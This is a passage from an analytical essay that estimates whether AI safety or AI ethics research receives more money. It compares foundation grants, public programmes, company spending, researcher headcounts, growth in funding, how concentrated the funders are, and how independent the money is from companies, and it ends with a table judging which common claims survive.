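lowest ratio = S / (E + M + U)

highest ratio = (S + M + U) / E

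In an invented country, S is $100 million, E is $40 million, M is $30 million and U is $50 million. The ratio of safety money to ethics money is 100/120, or 0.83, if M and U both count as ethics, and 180/40, or 4.5, if they both count as safety, so either field could have more money.

The break-even share helps to judge how likely a reversal is. If p is the share of the unclear money that went to ethics, the two totals are equal when

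S + (1 − p)(M + U) = E + p(M + U)

and solving for p gives

p = (S − E + M + U) / (2(M + U)).

In the example, p is 140/160, or 87.5%. Ethics leads only if it received more than $70 million of the unclear $80 million. If it received 80% of that money, safety would still lead by $116 million to $104 million.

A result above 100% means safety leads however one divides the unclear money, and a result below zero means ethics does. When the unclear money is far larger than the gap between S and E, the break-even share is close to 50%, and one can tell almost nothing from the clearly labelled grants about which field gets more money.

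The size of U is often unknown, but we can still calculate how large it would have to be to make a reversal possible. In the example, safety funding exceeds ethics and mixed grants combined by $30 million, so an undisclosed sum smaller than that could not change the order.

Some of the unclear money may belong to neither field. The bounds still hold, but a reversal becomes harder. If $20 million of the $80 million paid for something else, ethics would need all of the remaining $60 million to match safety. The bounds can be wrong if S or E contains errors, such as a grant for pandemic research filed under AI safety.

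### Foundation money

The 2025 entries in the 2026 digest of safety funders add up to about $554 million, with some double counting. They also don't all measure the same thing. For example, AISTOF, a fund with several donors, has not reported how much it gave away, so its $10 million entry appears to be a third of what it raised over three years.

Nobody has compiled a similar list for ethics, so the ratio depends on which pledges and grants one uses instead. Each row in this table is an illustration that compares the digest's $554 million for 2025 with ethics money from other sources, often from other years.

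| Illustration | Ethics money | Kind and year | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI's first pooled grants | $8 million | Awards, 2026 | 69 to 1 |
| Those grants and the open call | $18 million | Awards and money set aside, 2026 | 31 to 1 |
| Humanity AI's $500 million, spread evenly | $100 million a year | Five-year pledge, 2025 | 5.5 to 1 |
| The pledge and McGovern's grants on AI governance and harms | $109 million | Pledge and awards, 2025 | 5.1 to 1 |
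| The pledge and all of McGovern's grants | $176 million | Pledge and awards, 2025 | 3.2 to 1 |
| The row above and the OpenAI Foundation's community grants | $216 million | Pledge and awards, 2025 | 2.6 to 1 |
| The row above and Current AI's opening $400 million over five years | $296 million | Pledges and awards, 2025 | 1.9 to 1 |
| The same, but with Current AI's $2.5 billion target | $716 million | Pledge, awards and a target, 2025 | 0.8 to 1 |

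The ratio of 69 to 1 is misleading because it compares a full year of safety grants with the first round from one pooled fund. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI also make grants directly, and some of those count towards their pledge. The ratio of 5.5 to 1 avoids this problem but depends on the foundations paying the full $500 million in equal instalments and spending all of it on ethics.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted community grants to 208 organisations in December 2025, or about $195,000 each. The recipients work to strengthen their communities, so the money could count as ethics, as mixed or as neither. It is also easy to count twice, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, separately from the OpenAI Foundation's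 own pledge. This is probably the same money attributed to a different giver, since the size and purposes match the People-First AI Fund.

Current AI is an initiative that promises to steer AI towards the public interest. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), it started at the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025 with $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The paper argues that Current AI, Humanity AI and the McGovern Foundation pay for awareness of AI's problems but not for checks on the systems themselves. Anyone who accepts that criticism might count much of these funders' money as neither safety nor ethics funding.

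Ethics leads only in the last row, which compares money Current AI hopes to raise with money safety funders have already given. The digest's expected amounts for safety funding in 2026 total almost $1.8 billion, and using that figure instead puts safety ahead by about 2.5 to 1.

Some lists of ethics funding also include money that counts as safety here. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026) begins its account of funding for AI ethics, fairness and governance with the Humanity AI pledge and $40 million from a single Open Philanthropy call. The digest lists Open Philanthropy under its new name and counts its AI grants as safety. Anyone who took the ethics total from *AI Ethics Grants* and the safety total from the digest could count the same $40 million in both.

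The ethics figures also miss grants that foundations file under other headings. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) interviewed 11 European foundations and studied public information about another 32. It found that few of them used the words "artificial intelligence" in their programmes or strategies.

### The worst case for safety's lead

Worst-case bounds give a stricter test of safety's lead among foundations. This test assumes that $500 million of the digest's total is clearly for safety. It leaves out the other $54 million to allow for grants from Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund that may have paid for other causes. Money clearly for ethics comes to about $15 million, with $6 million from Humanity AI's first pooled grants and $9 million from McGovern.

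The unclear money comes to $335 million:

- $54 million from the safety digest
- $94 million of Humanity AI's average annual pledge
- $66 million of McGovern's grants
- $41 million in community grants from the OpenAI Foundation
- $80 million a year from Current AI

If all the disputed money were counted as ethics funding, safety would still lead by $500 million to $350 million, or 1.4 to 1. If it were all counted as safety funding, the ratio would be 56 to 1. Ethics would need 122% of the disputed money to draw level, so no division of it puts ethics ahead. The 1.4 ratio also overstates ethics funding, because it includes McGovern's money for farming advice and medical tools. Leaving out McGovern's $66 million and the community grants raises the lowest ratio to 2.1 to 1.

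For ethics to lead, all the unclear money would have to count as ethics, and errors and omissions would have to total more than $150 million a year, which is more than Humanity AI's entire annual pledge. These could include double counting in the safety digest and ethics grants missing from the list. Unlisted ethics grants worldwide might total that much.

Adding the OpenAI Foundation's full $25 billion pledge for health and AI resilience to the unclear money would lower the break-even share to 51%, and the clearly labelled grants would hardly affect the comparison. The pledge has no schedule, so it does not belong in an annual total, and much of it may pay for medical research. Its size still shows that today's totals are a poor guide to the next decade.

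### Adding governments

Counting public programmes makes it uncertain whether safety or ethics received more money. The safety total can include Britain's £100 million taskforce and the $15 million that remains of the NSF's safety programme after subtracting Open Philanthropy's share. The ethics total can include the $20 million programme on fairness in AI that the NSF ran with Amazon. Britain's £31 million consortium on responsible AI is hard to assign to either total.

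Two other sums come from a commercial grants website and need checking. Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* mentions a recent European call worth €307 million for trustworthy AI services and data sovereignty. Almeida, on the same site, mentions $18 million for the first group of projects in an NSF programme on responsible technology. Neither description gives a separate amount for safety or ethics.

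The next table adds these programmes to the foundation money, then company spending. It converts pounds at $1.30 and euros at $1.15. Every row is illustrative, as it combines annual grants with one-off programmes from different years and sources.

| Illustration, in $ millions | Safety | Ethics | Unclear | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 500 | 15 | 335 | 1.4 | 56 | Safety always leads |
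| With public programmes | 645 | 35 | 746 | 0.83 | 40 | 91% |
| With safety staff at four companies | 1,145 | 35 | 746 | 1.5 | 54 | Safety always leads, if companies spend nothing on ethics |
| With TikTok's trust and safety budget as safety | 3,145 | 35 | 746 | 4.0 | 111 | Safety always leads |
| With the same budget as ethics | 1,145 | 2,035 | 746 | 0.41 | 0.93 | Ethics always leads |

If public programmes are counted, ethics could have received more money than safety, but only if more than 91% of the unclear money went to ethics. This is possible only because of the European call, without which the lowest ratio of safety to ethics money would be 1.5. Some of the call's money probably went to data infrastructure, which belongs to neither field, so ethics is less likely to be ahead than the bounds suggest.

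Other European programmes could still shift the balance. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a 2023 analysis by Galdon Clavell of two decades of EU research funding, which found that fewer than a third of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy, or ethics and responsibility. The analysis counted calls, not euros, and a call can mention ethics without funding any work on it. But Granted AI puts the European Commission's planned annual investment in AI at more than €3 billion. If a tenth of that went to ethics, it would exceed Humanity AI's pledge and all of McGovern's grants combined.

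The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists up to £4 million in small grants from Britain's AI Security Institute for protecting society's systems. The table leaves them out because they are too small to change the order and may come from the budget of the institute, which grew out of the £100 million taskforce.

The definition of safety matters more at this stage than it did for foundations. Under a strict definition that covers only catastrophic risk, it is unclear how much of the taskforce's and the NSF's money counts. Counting all $145 million as unclear cuts the lowest ratio from 0.83 to 0.54 and the break-even share from 91% to 76%. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, ethics money could hardly exceed safety money.

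### Adding companies

The first company row in the table adds about $500 million for safety staff. Most of that is the earlier estimate of $485 million for Anthropic, which assumes its safety team grew as fast as the rest of the company. The remainder is McAleese's older estimate for DeepMind, OpenAI and Conjecture.

Safety appears certain to lead in that row only because there is no matching estimate of what companies spend on fairness, privacy and other ethics work. If they spent more than $364 million a year on it, the lowest ratio would fall below 1 again. No public figure rules this out, so it is unknown which field gets more money once company budgets are counted.

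The safety estimate also depends heavily on the headcount used. The most recent headcount of the field lists only 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, compared with the 808 used to calculate the $485 million. At the same $600,000 each, 40 people would cost $24 million, and the lowest ratio would be about 0.88, even with company ethics spending left at zero.

Trust and safety spending can decide the comparison by itself. If TikTok's stated budget of about $2 billion a year counts as AI safety, safety leads by at least 4 to 1. The budget could instead count as ethics, because it pays to protect people from harassment and other harms on a service that AI helps to run. Ethics then leads even if all the unclear money is counted as safety. Both results depend on one company's rounded figure, and most of the work belongs to neither field. The best choice is to leave trust and safety out, except for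 any part that a company can show went to work on the behaviour of AI models.

### Counting investment in laboratories

Critics of the wealth behind AI safety sometimes count investment in companies such as Anthropic. Adding the $704 million that Gebru cited to the foundation money brings the safety total to $1.2 billion. In the worst case, safety's lead over ethics then grows from 1.4:1 to 3.4:1. That was a one-off investment made several years ago, so the comparison is only another illustration.

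Extending the rule to other companies would make the safety total much larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. If all of that counted as safety, the worst-case ratio for foundations and investors would be 98 to 1. But that total includes many companies that nobody would call a safety laboratory, and most of the money pays for building and selling AI.

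The report uses the same investment figure for the opposite purpose, to show how little money goes to making society resilient to AI. Counting equity as safety money would turn this shortage into a surplus.

### How many people share the money?

A field with more money can still have less per researcher. Comparing funding per person requires headcounts of both fields that use the same method and cover the people paid from that money. The published counts do not meet both conditions.

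*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most recent count for safety, gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. It lists 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, found through Google and an AI research tool, and estimates staff numbers from their websites. For some organisations, the number is a guess at how many staff work on safety.

The list includes some organisations that others would classify under ethics. It counts 15 people at the AI Now Institute, whose Humanity AI grant counts as ethics money in the table of pooled grants. It also counts 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A member of the Leverhulme Centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research, a safety organisation, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

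Other commenters thought the total was too low. One academic pointed out that it counted only people at AI safety organisations, while many safety researchers work at organisations that do not call themselves that. The analyst agreed. The total is also becoming outdated, since a 2026 review of hiring in the field forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety research fellowships that year.

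No comparable count of full-time staff exists for ethics. The closest is Roytburg and Miller's count of authors, which used the same method for both fields.

| Headcount | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents at listed safety organisations, 2025 | About 1,100 | No count | No count |
| Conference authors, 2020 to 2025 | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Conference authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

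Roytburg and Miller's figures give 1.3 safety authors for each ethics author. If funding were divided along the same lines, a safety-to-ethics funding ratio above 1.3 would mean more money per safety researcher than per ethics researcher. But that threshold depends on how the mixed authors are classified. Counting them all as safety researchers raises it to 1.8, and counting them all as ethics researchers lowers it to 0.87. Among authors with at least two papers, the same two choices give ratios of 3.6 and 0.37.

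If safety had 1.8 times as many people as ethics but only 1.4 times as much foundation money, as in the worst case above, it would have less money per researcher. Safety's clear lead in total foundation money therefore does not prove that it has more per researcher.

Dividing the dollar totals by the number of these authors would be a mistake. Universities and companies employ many of them, and a student with one paper on image recognition counts as much as a full-time safety researcher. The conferences also leave out many of the lawyers, sociologists and campaigners who receive ethics grants. Dividing the safety total by 1,100 full-time staff would fail for a similar reason, because foundations do not pay the salaries of the 75 who work for Britain's AI Security Institute or the 85 who are technical researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

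*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. These counts are nearly equal because of how the papers were collected, so they don't measure the relative size of the fields. The ethics papers are the proceedings of two conferences since 2018. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 by searching the publications of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

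Costs also differ between kinds of research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asks funders to allow for the higher cost of research with human participants. An ethics team that pays hundreds of people for interviews might complete fewer studies than a safety team that has the same budget but only runs tests on a small model. A safety team that needs a lot of computing power could complete fewer studies than the ethics team. Equal funding per person would therefore not mean that both fields could do the same amount of research.

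### Which field is growing faster?

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives about 400 safety staff in 2022, and the count for 2025 is 1,100, an average growth rate of 40% a year. Technical staff rose from about 300 to 600 and non-technical staff from 100 to 500. Some of this growth may come from a more thorough search for organisations. A separate estimate, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also gives about 400, but an earlier, rougher version gave 300, and its author warned that the result depended heavily on personal judgement.

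Safety funding seems to be growing even faster, if donors carry out their plans. The digest's expected amounts for 2026 are more than three times its total for 2025. About half of that increase comes from Coefficient Giving. The extrapolated $350 million for Longview Philanthropy is much less certain.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is the only large funder on the ethics side with annual totals for three consecutive years. It gave $66.4 million in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *McGovern Foundation Awards $66 Million to Advance A.I. for the Public Good* (2024). The foundation reported $73.5 million for 2024 and $75.8 million for 2025, increases of 11% and 3%. These totals mostly cover uses of AI, and one foundation cannot represent the whole field. Humanity AI's $500 million pledge could make ethics funding grow much faster, but nobody can tell how much of it is an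 increase without knowing what the ten members gave before 2025.

### How many funders does each field have?

A field with one very large donor may have more money and still be more vulnerable. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, nearly three-quarters of the safety money counted in the digest could disappear.

One way economists measure this kind of concentration is to square each funder's share of the total, add the squares and divide 1 by the result. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. Eight of the funders in the digest gave money in 2025, but by this measure safety had the equivalent of only 1.8. The true number could be a little higher, because Longview advises several donors, or lower, because Coefficient Giving supports some of the other funders on the list.

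Humanity AI's ten members would score 10 if they gave equal amounts. They have not published their shares, but even if one gave half the money and the other nine split the rest evenly, the score would be 3.6. McGovern and other funders outside the group would add to that. The ten foundations decide jointly on grants from the pooled fund, so an organisation they reject does not have ten separate chances. Their direct grants still provide more alternatives than most safety organisations have.

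The largest safety funder recognises the problem. Coefficient Giving has published an argument for why more philanthropists should fund work on AI safety.

### Who is free of company control?

Researchers may also consider themselves better funded if their money does not come from the companies they study. In-house safety researchers have large budgets but little control over them, while a small foundation grant can give an ethics researcher more freedom to criticise the companies.

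Figures on company funding rarely separate AI safety from AI ethics. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined papers at leading AI conferences and found that 61% had funding, with large technology companies funding about 10% on average. Public bodies and non-profits were the main supporters. Most of these papers concern neither safety nor ethics, so the averages could hide a large difference between the two fields. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 58% of the ethics faculty whose funding they could trace had received company money, but they did not count safety faculty separately.

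Foundation money is not always independent of companies either. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI and accounts for $250 million, or 14%, of the digest's expected safety money for 2026. Two major safety donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, have investments in Anthropic. On the ethics side, the Omidyar Network also holds a stake in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's community grants come from the same source as its safety grants. These ties don't show that anyone has changed a research result to please a company, but they make it hard to rank the fields by independence.

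### Which claims survive?

The foundation totals give some support to Gebru's complaint about wealthy donors, because safety receives more than ethics even in the case least favorable to it. The totals do not show whether those donors steer AI research in harmful ways. McAleese expected nearer-term problems to attract more money. That is wrong for the foundations counted here, but it could still be right for public and company spending, especially if trust and safety counts as ethics.

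*Studying People to Study AI* makes the narrower claim that past grants mainly went to technical safety, especially alignment. Its examples include OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Both fit the description, but two chosen programmes can't establish how most of the money was spent. Testing the claim would require sorting a complete list of grants by research method.

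| Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations give more to safety than to ethics | Survives for the funders counted | Whether more than $150 million a year in errors and missing ethics grants exists |
| Safety gets a particular multiple of ethics funding, such as five times | Depends on the definition | Whether the ethics total uses awards, pledges or targets, and includes uses of AI |
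| Safety leads once public programmes count | Depends on the definition | How much "trustworthy AI" money is for ethics |
| Companies spend more on safety than on ethics | Untestable | Companies do not publish comparable budgets |
| Ethics leads once online platforms count | Depends on the definition | Whether trust and safety is ethics, safety or neither |
| Safety researchers have more money each | Untestable | No headcount of ethics staff matches the money |
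| Safety funding is growing faster | Untestable for the fields as wholes | Earlier totals for ethics funders other than McGovern |
| Ethics has a wider range of funders | Survives for foundations | How closely the ethics foundations coordinate their grants |
| Ethics funding is freer of company control | Untestable | Funding disclosures that separate the two fields |
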